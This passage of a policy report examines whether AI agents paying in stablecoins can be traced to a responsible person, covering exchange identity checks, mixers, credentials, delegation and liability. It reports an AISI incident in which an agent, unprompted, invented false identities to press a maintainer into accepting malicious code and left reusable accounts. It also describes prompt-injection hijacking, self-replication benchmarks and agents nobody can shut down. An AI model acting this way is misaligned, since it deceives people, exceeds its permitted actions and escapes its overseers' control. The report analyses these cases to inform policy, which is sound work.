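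They had a strong reason not to ask for identification earlier. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, admitted he knew that identity checks would drive some customers away. Losing the biggest customers would have reduced revenue most. According to FinCEN, those in Binance's "VIP" programme brought in between two-thirds and three-quarters of its trading revenue in 2019. Staff had a procedure for hinting to these customers that investigators were looking at their accounts. A Treasury statement on the IRS website says Binance's former chief compliance officer told staff that Zhao's policy was not to report suspicious transactions.

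Coinbase's problems look more like a lack of capacity. In January 2023 it agreed to a $100 million settlement with New York's financial regulator. According to King & Spalding's *AML Enforcement in 2023 No 'Grey Zones' for Cryptocurrency Providers*, the regulator alleged that Coinbase had treated customer checks as a box-ticking exercise and that its compliance staff could not keep up with its growth. More than 100,000 alerts about suspicious payments were waiting for review, along with over 14,000 customers who needed closer examination. But Coinbase had also chosen to keep signing up customers faster than it could check them. The case is relevant to agents because Coinbase launched x402 and runs a facilitator for it.

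The penalties may have been too small to make checking the more profitable choice. KuCoin earned about $184.5 million in fees from American customers and paid $297.4 million in penalties. A firm that cared only about money would expect to gain from skipping the checks unless its chance of getting caught was above 62%, because 62% of $297.4 million is about $184.5 million. Binance made $1.6 billion in profit from American customers and paid $4.3 billion, so its break-even chance was about 37%.

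These percentages are rough. Many American customers would have stayed and shown identification, so the gain from skipping checks on them was smaller. But both exchanges also earned fees from customers in other countries who may have valued anonymity, and they could use the money for years before they paid the penalties. Executives may fear prison more than a corporate fine. Zhao, the former chief executive, served four months, and President Trump pardoned him in October 2025.

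Enforcement did change what the exchanges ask for. Ling and colleagues traced the funding of three x402 wallets to Binance and Gate, and the payments they studied were made long after Binance had stopped unidentified customers from trading. An investigator with a court order should therefore find a name in Binance's files, which might not have been true in 2020, but the name could still belong to a straw principal.

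### Most countries with a Travel Rule have not enforced it

These exchanges wanted American customers, which gave American prosecutors influence over them. Elsewhere, the checks depend on local regulators. A good measure of those regulators' progress is how well they have put the Travel Rule into practice. The rule requires crypto firms to pass on the sender's and recipient's details with a transfer, and it works only if the firms at both ends follow it. If an exchange sends a customer's name to a foreign exchange that doesn't keep it, an investigator who starts from the receiving exchange may find nothing.

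The FATF's July *Targeted Update on Implementation of the FATF Standards* (2026) found that 91 of 109 responding jurisdictions (83%) had passed a law to apply the rule, up from 73% a year earlier. But 55 of the 91 had taken no enforcement or supervisory action on it, such as issuing a finding or directive to a firm. The FATF describes this share in its summary as "almost half", but 55 of 91 is 60%.

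The FATF suggests this is partly because many of the laws are new, and regulators may still be setting up supervision or getting firms to fix problems informally. If so, the number of countries taking action should rise quickly over the next two years.

The survey also relies on governments' own answers, which nobody has verified. The FATF assumes that the 58 jurisdictions that did not answer have made no progress. FATF inspections give a less favourable picture, with only 43 of 149 jurisdictions meeting or mostly meeting the requirement for crypto firms' preventive measures, which include customer checks and the Travel Rule. Some of those ratings are several years old, so the true position is probably between the survey and inspection results.

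Licensing shows a similar gap. Of 130 jurisdictions that had neither banned crypto firms nor planned to, 95 required them to be licensed or registered, but only 76 had licensed or registered any. Regulators told the FATF that they struggle to find out who is running a crypto business.

An exchange can also move to a country with weaker supervision and serve customers in other countries online. The companies behind OKX and KuCoin were both based in Seychelles. Only 39 of 114 jurisdictions said they required both firms based there and certain firms based abroad to have licences. According to the FATF, some offshore exchanges advise customers on getting around local restrictions, and some charge less than law-abiding competitors because they spend less on compliance.

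Seychelles has since begun licensing crypto firms and adopted the Travel Rule. In 2026 it received the second-highest of the FATF's four grades. That grade measures whether the required laws and powers exist, not whether exchanges there check their customers properly.

### Payments with no firm in the middle

Even if every exchange followed the rules, it would see only part of what an agent does. Suppose a developer withdraws $50 of USDC from an exchange to a self-hosted wallet, then moves $20 to an agent's wallet. The agent pays a seller for data, and the seller spends the money on computing power. The exchange takes part only in the first of these four transfers.

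Under FATF guidance, the exchange should collect the sender's and recipient's details for that first transfer, even though no firm manages the receiving wallet. For the other three transfers, nobody has a duty to identify the people involved, keep records or report suspicious activity, unless the law comes to treat the facilitator as a regulated firm. The FATF's *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) calls transfers like these, which no regulated firm handles, a key vulnerability of stablecoins.

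All four transfers still appear on the ledger, but each extra wallet between the exchange and a purchase makes the link to a name less certain. The ledger entry would look the same whether the $20 went to the developer's own agent, to a friend or to a stranger in return for work. An investigator would have to ask the developer, who might have lost the records or have a reason to lie.

Nobody knows how much money moves between self-hosted wallets. The FATF once tried to measure it, but the data companies' figures differed too much for it to publish a reliable total. In the July survey, 58 of the 66 jurisdictions that rated such transfers considered them high-risk. Only 31 of 133 jurisdictions said they collected data to assess that risk, so the ratings must be based largely on individual cases.

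North Korean organisations have used stablecoins in deals for military equipment and for raw materials such as copper, according to an international sanctions-monitoring group that the FATF cites. Because the other side accepted stablecoins, nobody had to convert them into dollars at an exchange. For now, many criminals still need ordinary money eventually, and often get it from unlicensed brokers or from exchanges that ignore the rules.

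### What criminals use and what stablecoins are used for

Stablecoins made up 84%, or about $129 billion, of the $154 billion in illicit crypto transactions that Chainalysis identified in 2025, but only about 30% of all crypto transactions on public ledgers. Criminals evidently like stablecoins for the same reasons that agents' developers do: the price is steady, transfers are quick and many people accept them.

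Most of the money moved in stablecoins has no known link to crime. Chainalysis estimates that illicit transactions are less than 1% of the crypto volume it can attribute. Even if they were a full 1%, stablecoins' 84% share of them would be 0.84% of all crypto volume. Stablecoins make up 30% of all volume, so about 2.8% of the money moved in them would have a known link to crime.

This calculation combines figures from two companies that use different methods, and it counts only addresses that investigators have already linked to crime. The true share could be several times higher. Even then, most users of self-hosted wallets would be doing nothing illegal, so a rule that treated them all as suspects would mostly burden innocent people.

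Agents' purchases are tiny compared with these totals. The $129 billion is roughly 2,500 times the value of all the x402 payments Hodge counted over sixteen months. Stopping every unidentified agent from paying would therefore barely reduce crypto crime today.

### Software that no company admits to running

Decentralised finance (DeFi) consists of services, such as currency exchange and lending, that smart contracts carry out automatically. A customer can swap one token for another without opening an account or handing the money to a company. An AI agent can do the same, since it only needs a wallet.

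The FATF divides these services into three groups: those controlled by an identifiable person or company, those with a controller whom outsiders can't readily identify, and those that nobody controls. Its standards cover the first two groups, and it believes many services are "decentralised in name only". A regulator therefore has to find out who can change the software, who collects the fees or who has enough votes to decide.

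In the July survey, 132 of 142 jurisdictions had not identified any DeFi service on their territory that qualified as a regulated firm. Although 44 said that their measures to reduce risk applied to DeFi, only four had required licences or registration, two had licensed or registered a service, and one had taken enforcement action.

Identity checks could instead be built into the currency. The FATF describes a planned Swiss stablecoin whose smart contract would allow transfers only between approved wallets. Banks or crypto firms would verify the owner of each wallet, including self-hosted ones, before approving it. An agent using this coin would have a known owner from its first payment, as would every seller it paid. This would close the gap in checks on payments between self-hosted wallets without giving sellers any new duty.

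But people can choose a different coin. The FATF warns that approved lists may drive away users who want privacy. Developers would probably leave as well if getting each agent's wallet approved took longer than the agent's task. A Cambodian financial group launched its own dollar stablecoin after an issuer froze more than $29 million linked to the group, and advertised the new coin as immune to freezing. The FATF reports that the group laundered at least $4 billion between 2021 and 2025.

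### What happened when the US sanctioned Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash shows what a government can do about a payment service that no company controls. It is a mixer, which pools deposits from many people so that the ledger no longer shows whose money is coming out. In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned it, which made it illegal for Americans to use. But nobody could shut it down, because no one could change its main smart contracts.

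The sanctions worked at first. Chainalysis found that the money flowing into Tornado Cash fell by 68% over the next 30 days. Its website went offline, and exchanges became wary of money that had passed through it. Law-abiding users had good reason to leave, even though the software still ran.

The effect faded while the sanctions were still in force. Deposits reached about $1.9 billion in the first half of 2024, more than in all of 2023, although part of the increase came from a rise in the price of ether, the main currency deposited. People who were already breaking the law had less to lose by staying than other users, so the sanctions may have changed who used the service more than how much money went through it.

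Some of the early fall in use might have happened without the sanctions, since crypto markets were already in a slump in 2022 and Dutch police arrested one of the developers two days after the sanctions began. Other mixers also make an imperfect comparison, because their users and developers saw what had happened and may have changed their behaviour.

The sanctions on Tornado Cash ended because of a legal challenge. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its authority, because smart contracts that nobody can change are not "property" that it can sanction. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the list in March 2025, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*. It is hard to tell from later use how much the sanctions had reduced it, because use had already recovered before the removal, ether's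 price swung widely during 2025, and the continuing prosecution of a developer may have kept some people away.

In 2025 a jury convicted that developer, Roman Storm, on the money-transmitting charge but could not agree on the charges of money laundering and sanctions evasion. Prosecutors want to retry him on those two charges. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports that the judge has set the retrial for 26 April 2027 and has yet to rule on Storm's request for an acquittal. According to the DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group that supports Storm, the conviction carries a maximum of five years in prison.

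Storm's conviction matters to x402 facilitators because, like him, they never hold the money they help to move. They do more than he did to move each payment, since they submit the transfer themselves. The DeFi Education Fund overstated the risk for most programmers when it warned the court that upholding the conviction would give the government "unlimited power to prosecute any software developer" whose code others misuse. But a small facilitator might reasonably start checking its customers, or close, before a court has decided whether it must make those checks.

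If the conviction stands, prosecutors will have a way to pursue people who write and promote payment software, which the sanctions did not reliably provide. But convicting those people won't stop software that already runs without them.

### Cases that the open ledger has solved

Supporters of public blockchains reply that people who try to hide payments often fail, because the evidence is permanent. Investigators can still study a bitcoin payment from 2011, with better tools than existed then, whereas a cash payment from that year would be almost impossible to trace today.

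Roman Sterlingov, for example, ran Bitcoin Fog, a mixer designed to make bitcoin hard to trace. Investigators still traced payments connected with setting up the service, made about ten years earlier, to an exchange account in his name. A federal appeals court has upheld his conviction and found the forensic evidence sufficiently reliable, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*.

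Tracing can also work for small sums. In a French case the FATF describes, an exchange noticed that a customer regularly sent small amounts of stablecoins to the same outside wallet for no obvious reason. Software linked that wallet to addresses already under sanctions for financing terrorism. The exchange then gave the French authorities the payment records and the customer's identity.

In India, an exchange spotted a group of customers in Southeast Asia who used their accounts only to receive stablecoins, sell them at once and withdraw rupees. It reached 21 of them, and the authorities concluded that Indians working in scam centres were sending their wages home. Location data showed 241 users in or near scam compounds in Cambodia, including some compounds that investigators had not known about.

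In each of these three cases, investigators traced the payments on the ledger and identified the person through an exchange. Without the exchange's records, the French investigators would have had only a suspicious pattern between two addresses. These successes are therefore a strong argument for identity checks at exchanges, and they weaken the case for a register of every agent. They give little support to having no compulsory identification at all.

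The French and Indian cases also don't show how often tracing fails, because governments submitted them to the FATF as useful examples, and failed investigations are seldom chosen for that. In February 2025 North Korean hackers stole nearly $1.46 billion in crypto and spread it through mixers and more than 125,000 wallets. Much of the money's movement was publicly visible, and investigators knew who had taken it, but no court that wanted to try the thieves could reach them.

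The FATF notes that tracing software can miss sophisticated attempts to hide money, that different companies' tools give results that are hard to compare, and that interpreting those results takes specialist training. Cost also limits tracing. The police will pay for it in a terrorism case, but a clinic that has lost $40,000 in bookings might have to pay without knowing whether the trail leads to anyone with money.

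The clinic has one advantage over the police in these cases because the owner of the agent that overloaded its booking system was careless and may never have tried to hide. Such a person probably bought USDC under their own name at a large exchange and sent it directly to the agent, so the trace would be short and fairly cheap. Someone under sanctions who wants an agent to buy computing power will plan for a trace from the start and look for an exchange that doesn't check customers' identities.

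## Does an agent's credential lead to someone who can answer for harm?

A short, cheap trace would give the clinic the name of an exchange's customer. The clinic would still have to show that this customer's agent rented the servers, that the customer directed it, and that the customer is legally required to pay. A credential should help with the first two, because it ties an agent's signature to a verified person. But even if every signature is valid, the clinic may still have nobody to hold responsible.

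### A valid signature and a copied key

A signature proves only that someone used a particular key, and many companies can't say much more than that about their own agents. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a review of about 80 sources, cites a survey by the software vendor Gravitee in which 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% gave agents their own identities. If twelve of a company's agents share a key, the hosting company's log shows one customer. That is enough for the clinic to sue the company, unless a contractor or thief also has the key, but the company may not know which agent to switch off.

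An ordinary API key works for anyone who copies it. With a newer method, proof of possession, the agent signs each request with a private key it never sends, so a thief who intercepts one request can't make another. The SPIFFE standard uses short-lived certificates, issued only after software on the same machine has checked which program is requesting one. Neither method helps much once the thief controls the machine.

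Otsuka and colleagues assessed ten standards and guidelines as they stood in April 2026 and rated only SPIFFE ready for production. These are the most relevant to an agent that buys things:

| Standard | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE | Which program is making a request | What the program may do |
| OAuth 2.0 | A user's permission for one application to act | Permission that passes through several agents |
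| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Connecting an agent to tools, with a login | A separate check for each tool, and any link from an action to the permission behind it |
| Agent2Agent (A2A) | A signed card that describes an agent | Independent confirmation of what the card says |
| AIMS, an early internet draft | Binding an agent to its owner | A finished security section, which still read "TODO" |
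| EU digital identity wallet | Citizens' identities | Agents |

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a system in which an agent's identifier is a scrambled form of its public key, so an agent can't simply choose another's. An organisation refuses any request without a key before its own agents see it. In a simulation, this stopped every attacker without credentials. That result follows almost directly from the rule, and it is little evidence of how the system would handle an attacker with a stolen key.

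Strict requirements can also leave investigators with fewer records. Otsuka and colleagues argue that when a company's systems block agents without approved credentials, employees who need those agents run them elsewhere, where the company keeps no logs.

The owner of the agent that rented the servers could also lie and say that someone had copied the key, which the clinic would find hard to disprove. British law has dealt with a similar problem in bank payments. A bank must normally refund a payment that its customer did not authorise, and a record that someone used the right login doesn't by itself prove that the customer authorised it. No comparable rule assigns the burden of proof for self-hosted wallets. A legislature could make the registered owner answerable for everything signed with a key until the owner reports it stolen. That would help the clinic, but owners who didn't notice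 a theft in time would be answerable for what the thief did.

### When agents hire other agents

Suppose the owner's agent had to test whether a new website could handle heavy traffic, and it hired a testing agent from a second company instead of renting the servers itself. That agent hired a traffic generator from a third company, which sent the traffic to the clinic by mistake.

If all three agents had belonged to one owner, the clinic would hardly need to know which of them was at fault. In the Chinese system, for example, an agent and any helpers that share its key can all be traced to the same owner. But when work passes between companies, the clinic needs to know who hired whom.

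Otsuka and colleagues found no protocol in use that can prove which human authorised an action after three or four hand-offs. In the Gravitee survey, only 24.4% of organisations said they could fully see how their agents communicated with one another.

Several proposals would record the hand-offs. *HDP* (2026) signs each one, but its first version always uses the key of whoever issued the original permission. A signature therefore shows that the issuer recorded a hand-off, not that a particular agent took part. The next version is supposed to give each agent its own key.

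*Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) deals with companies that let one another's agents use their data. The data's owner limits which fields an agent may see, what it may do with them and how many times the job may be passed on. Each helper, meaning an agent that receives the job from another agent, has its own key and presents a chain of signatures that leads back to the first agent. The owner's software counts the signatures to check how many times the job has been passed on. It recalculates the helper's rights at each request, so an old chain gives no access after the owner has cancelled the agreement.

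A chain of signatures can still lead to an innocent company if a thief steals a key partway along. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) shows how requiring two signatures would prevent this:

1. Company A's agent hires Company B's agent, and both companies sign a record of the hand-off.
2. A thief copies B's key and uses it to attack the clinic.
3. The thief signs a false record, which says that A ordered the attack.
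4. If B's signature were enough, the record would look genuine. Because A has not signed it, an investigator can reject it.

A is now in the clear, but B still has to explain an attack that carries its signature.

A perfect record of who hired whom doesn't determine who should pay. *RAILS* (2026), a proposal for settling trades between agents, would hold an agent responsible for both its own work and its choice of helpers. The common law is often more lenient. A business is generally liable for its employees' negligence but not for an independent contractor's, unless it chose the contractor carelessly or the work was especially dangerous. If courts treated the traffic generator as a contractor, the clinic might be able to sue only the third company, which could be a shell with four dollars in its wallet. Anyone planning a risky job would then have a reason to hire through a few such companies.

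The shared liability that Arbel and colleagues propose for businesses would counter this. They also consider training AI models to check one another's credentials voluntarily, but doubt that every developer would do it or that users would leave the training intact.

### A real name that belongs to somebody else

In *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), the Chinese system's designers, He, Shan and colleagues, accept that a credential can lead to a "definite" person who isn't the responsible one, such as a straw principal. They also concede that their system protects less against straw principals than a new check for each agent would, because it verifies each person only once.

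An owner can also rent an account from someone who has already passed the check, or pass it with forged documents. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens with agents, but figures from finance suggest it would be common enough to matter. In the experiment by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, many banks did not ask for the real owner's documents. FinCEN's analysis of 2021 filings found that 69% of identity-related reports from US financial firms described criminals impersonating someone else, 18% described them breaking into real customers' accounts, and 13% described them getting round the verification. These are shares of reports of suspicious activity, so they don't show how many accounts are in a false name.

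Employers' checks have failed too. In July 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Korean workers pose as Americans. The workers used 68 stolen identities to get jobs at 309 US businesses. An employer usually sees a new worker on video and pays them thousands of dollars a month, so it has more chance and more reason to notice a false identity than a seller charging one cent for data.

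The law can still make a straw principal answer for the harm. In Britain, councils send parking fines to a car's registered keeper, even if someone else parked it. If the same rule applied to agents, fewer people would lend their names for a small fee, and those who did would have a reason to reveal who paid them. But the clinic would often win a judgment against someone who lent their name because they needed the money, and who couldn't pay $40,000.

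### Can an AI pass the check itself?

A skilled enough agent might not need a straw principal, because it could invent an owner and open an account in that name. Its credential would then lead to someone who doesn't exist.

In April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, published a benchmark called RepliBench. It measures the skills an AI would need to copy itself across the internet, including buying computing power and passing know-your-customer identity checks. AISI reported that models at the time still struggled with the identity checks.

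AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, showed rapid progress on the benchmark as a whole. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the tests. By summer 2025, two models succeeded over 60% of the time. They did best at obtaining money and computing power, the stages where identity checks would normally occur, but AISI gave no separate pass rate for the checks. The tests were simplified versions of the real tasks.

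AISI does not appear to have published a newer result for identity checks, and models have improved a great deal since 2025. Its latest relevant evidence came by accident, from a hacking exercise it ran 122 times with seven models in July 2026. In 10 of the runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, described in AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. Without being told to deceive anyone, it created several false identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. It also left behind accounts with instructions for reusing them, and later agents found and used the accounts.

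The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off safety filters that normally apply to hacking. It had also misconfigured some tasks, making it appear to the agents that no permitted solution existed. The incident therefore doesn't show how often agents would do this in ordinary use.

This evidence shows that an agent may invent people without prompting when accounts are easy to open. It also shows that several agents can use one account in turn, after which the name on it reveals little about who is using it. It doesn't show that an AI can pass a bank's checks, because opening an account on a software site takes little more than an email address.

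### When an agent spends more than its limit

Even if the credential is genuine and leads to the right person, whether that person has to pay depends partly on what they told the agent to do.

Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) gives the example of a shopper who tells an agent to spend no more than £200, but the agent buys something for £202. The law firm's notes record the unattributed views of payments specialists at a June 2026 meeting, so they are informed opinion rather than settled law.

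If the agent were human, the law of agency would bind the shopper to a purchase within the £200 limit they had authorised. It would also bind them to the £202 purchase if their own conduct had led the seller to reasonably believe that the agent could spend that much. But the law of agency applies to persons, and an AI system isn't one. According to Clifford Chance, no legally recognised framework exists for giving an AI agent authority to pay.

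Courts and legislatures have mostly reached similar results by treating software as its user's tool. Nearly every US state has a law under which two programs can form a contract even if no human knew about it at the time. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for what its website chatbot had told a passenger about a fare. It rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

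A 2020 case in Singapore's highest court is closer to that of agents trading in crypto. Two programs had traded cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange, Quoine, had reversed the trades. The court held that the contracts stood. To decide whether the winning side had knowingly taken advantage of a mistake, it looked at what the programmer knew, since a program has no knowledge of its own. But it stressed that these programs always did the same thing in the same circumstances. An AI model can act differently each time, so the person who set it up may have had no idea what it would do.

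Whether the shopper is bound by the £202 purchase probably depends on what the seller saw. If the agent presented a signed mandate with a £200 limit, the seller knew that the agent was exceeding it and will struggle to keep the money. If the payment arrived through x402 with no mandate, the seller had no reason to doubt it, and the shopper is probably bound. The mandate therefore moves the risk from the shopper to the seller. That may make some sellers reluctant to ask for one, although a mandate also protects them from shoppers who falsely deny authorising a purchase.

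Vague instructions leave the user with less protection. *AI Agent Stablecoin Payments*, published by AMLBot, which sells payment-screening software, gives the example of an agent told to find and buy the best available dataset. The instruction doesn't limit the price, seller or time, so the user can hardly say that the agent exceeded it. Clifford Chance's participants expected lawsuits from users whose agents run up large bills while doing exactly what they were told.

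The participants thought existing law was mostly adequate for ordinary shoppers with clear mandates. In Britain, choosing a product for someone is usually unregulated, but starting a payment from their bank account is a regulated service. The agent's operator would have to hold a licence or work through a firm that does, and the shopper could demand a refund for a payment they never approved. Between businesses, contracts can divide the losses. Neither the payment rules nor these contracts give much protection to someone who pays from a self-hosted wallet and has no other contract with the seller.

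### Who pays when the victim bought nothing?

Contract law doesn't help the clinic, which never agreed to anything. It would normally have to show that the owner's carelessness caused the loss. Evidence that nobody was watching the agent would help. Unwatched agents may be common, since organisations in the Gravitee survey actively monitored or secured an average of only 47.1% of their agents.

The kind of loss the clinic suffered is a bigger obstacle. In the United States and England, courts often refuse damages for negligence when the victim has lost only money, with no injury or property damage. The clinic lost $40,000 in bookings, but its computers still work. It could argue that the traffic interfered with its equipment, but that claim is easier to win against someone who sent the traffic on purpose. So the clinic could lose its case even if it identified the owner and proved carelessness.

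Recent laws close some of the other gaps. Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The owner can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was partly to blame. New EU rules, which will apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and make its manufacturer liable for defects without proof of carelessness. But they cover only individuals' injuries, property damage and loss of private data, not a company's lost bookings. As of April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues knew of no country with a liability framework made for autonomous agents.

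The loss could fall on any of several parties:

| Party | What could make it pay | What could stand in the way |
|---|---|---|
| The owner | Careless instructions or supervision | The loss is purely financial, or the owner has no money |
| The developer of the model or agent | A defect, or a failure to warn of a known danger | Contracts with users often limit liability, and the owner may have changed the software |
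| The wallet provider | Ignoring a spending limit that it had promised to enforce | It made that promise to the owner, and a self-hosted wallet may have no provider |
| The seller, here the hosting company | Ignoring warnings, or breaking a duty to check its customers | It may have taken every precaution the law required |

Anti-money-laundering (AML) duties don't determine who must answer for harm. AMLBot divides these duties by role. The owner gives accurate information, the agent's operator enforces the mandate and keeps records, and the wallet provider may have to screen payments. A provider could fully meet its AML duties and still owe the clinic nothing, because a duty to report suspicious money isn't a duty to compensate everyone a customer harms.

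Some of Clifford Chance's participants called identity a red herring. They argued that courts already deal with harm caused by software, and one expected responsibility to fall on whoever owns the hardware. This argument is persuasive when a large retailer runs a shopping agent on its own site. It is less persuasive in the clinic's case, because the hardware belonged to a hosting company whose customer misused it.

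### Owners who are abroad, bankrupt or hijacked

Suppose a German court orders an owner to pay the clinic $40,000. If the owner's money is in another country, a court there usually has to recognise the judgment before the clinic can collect. A 2019 Hague convention makes this easier between the EU and Britain, among others, but the United States has signed but not ratified it. Hiring lawyers in two countries could easily cost more than the clinic lost. The participants at Clifford Chance's meeting pointed out that agents routinely pay across borders, while every set of rules they discussed was national.

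Identifying the owner also does little for the clinic if the owner is insolvent. If the owner is a company with $100,000 left after repaying its bank's secured loan, and it owes its other creditors $1 million, they each get ten cents on the dollar. The clinic then receives $4,000 of the $40,000 it is owed. A credential could warn sellers of this risk if it showed whether the owner had insurance or enough money, but most of the proposals focus on the owner's identity.

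When an agent is hijacked, its credential can lead to another victim of the attack. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or message that the agent reads, and the agent follows them. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the agent's credentials stay valid throughout. An agent that steals a database on an attacker's orders can still prove that it was allowed to open the database.

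The clinic might have a claim if the owner was careless, for example by letting the agent read unknown websites while it controlled a large wallet. If the owner took reasonable precautions, the only wrongdoer is the person who wrote the hidden instructions, and the agent's credential contains nothing about that person. The participants at Clifford Chance's meeting noted that one set of hidden instructions could hijack thousands of agents that share a weakness. The register would then give investigators thousands of names, but not the attacker's.

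If the hijacked agent spent its owner's money from a bank account, the owner may have a right to a refund, though it isn't settled whether a payment by a customer's own deceived agent counts as unauthorised. If the money came from a self-hosted wallet, the owner can usually only ask the stablecoin's issuer to freeze it or try to sue the thief.

### An agent that nobody controls

An agent can also outlast its owner. The person who started it may die, or the company may dissolve, while the agent keeps earning USDC from translations and paying for its own server. Someone might also release an agent and deliberately destroy every copy of the key that could stop it.

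According to Clifford Chance, existing law has no solution for agents that trade with one another without any person or company behind them. An AI system can't own property, make a contract or bear liability. If money moves between two wallets and neither belongs to a legal person, the ledger records a payment that the law doesn't recognise, and nobody could reconcile the ledger with the law in a dispute. Participants said that small-scale experiments of this kind were already under way.

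A credential identifies at most the last person who controlled the agent. The law could hold that person responsible until they shut the agent down or someone else registers as its owner, which would discourage people from abandoning agents. This rule wouldn't help much if the owner had died or never registered, or if the agent had invented its owner.

The clinic's best chance may be to stop the agent, since there may be nobody to sue. The agent needs a server, and usually a model and a stablecoin, and these tend to come from companies that a court can find. The hosting company can switch off the server once it knows of the damage, and the stablecoin's issuer can freeze the wallet. A court could then award the clinic whatever the wallet contains. If the credential expired every 90 days unless a living person renewed it, an agent with nobody to renew it would also lose access to sellers that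 check credentials. Most of these measures wouldn't work against an agent that runs on stolen computing power and trades with sellers that don't check.

### Following 100 harmful actions to the end

The weaknesses multiply because a case has to survive every step. Suppose investigators can trace 80% of harmful actions to an agent, 70% of those agents to the true principal, and that half of those principals then face a remedy:

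0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.28

Under these assumptions, someone answers for only 28 of every 100 harmful actions. The three percentages behind that figure are invented, since nobody has measured them, but the calculation shows how much a good identity check could achieve. If investigators found the true principal every time, the figure would rise to 40. If they still found the principal only 70% of the time, but three-quarters of those principals faced a remedy, it would rise to 42. A moderate improvement in the law would then help slightly more than perfect identification.

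An average also hides the difference between careless owners and people who plan to escape. The same 28 cases might divide like this:

| | Careless owners | Deliberate wrongdoers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Traced to an agent | 54 | 26 | 80 |
| Traced to the true principal | 46 | 10 | 56 |
| Ended in a remedy | 26 | 2 | 28 |

In this example, 43% of the careless owners answer for the harm, but only 5% of the deliberate wrongdoers do. Identity rules would then work mainly against people like the owner of the agent that overloaded the clinic. The rules would still be useful, because careless owners cause real losses and can take more care. But this is a weaker case for them than the one politicians usually make, which is about criminals.

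Each of the four positions strengthens a different part of the chain:

| Position | What it strengthens | What it leaves weak |
|---|---|---|
| Register every agent | The step from agent to principal. Shared liability can also give the victim a seller to sue | Straw principals, and owners whose limited liability protects their savings |
| Check identity where money enters and leaves | The step from agent to principal, through whoever funded the wallet. A freeze can preserve money for the victim | Proof of which agent used the wallet, and of whether the person who funded it was directing the agent |
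| Verify owners but keep them hidden | The step from action to agent, through a signed proof for each checked call, and the step from agent to principal | The remedy, because the victim needs an authority to start the trace, possibly in another country |
| Require no identification | Compensation, through deposits, insurance and duties on sellers that can pay without the owner's name | Both earlier steps, so the owner may never answer for the harm |

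Victims can be compensated even when no identified principal faces a remedy. If deposits and insurance paid the victims in a third of the 72 cases that otherwise fail, 24 more victims would be compensated, for a total of 52. The number of identified principals who faced a remedy would still be 28, though any owner who had put up a deposit would lose it.
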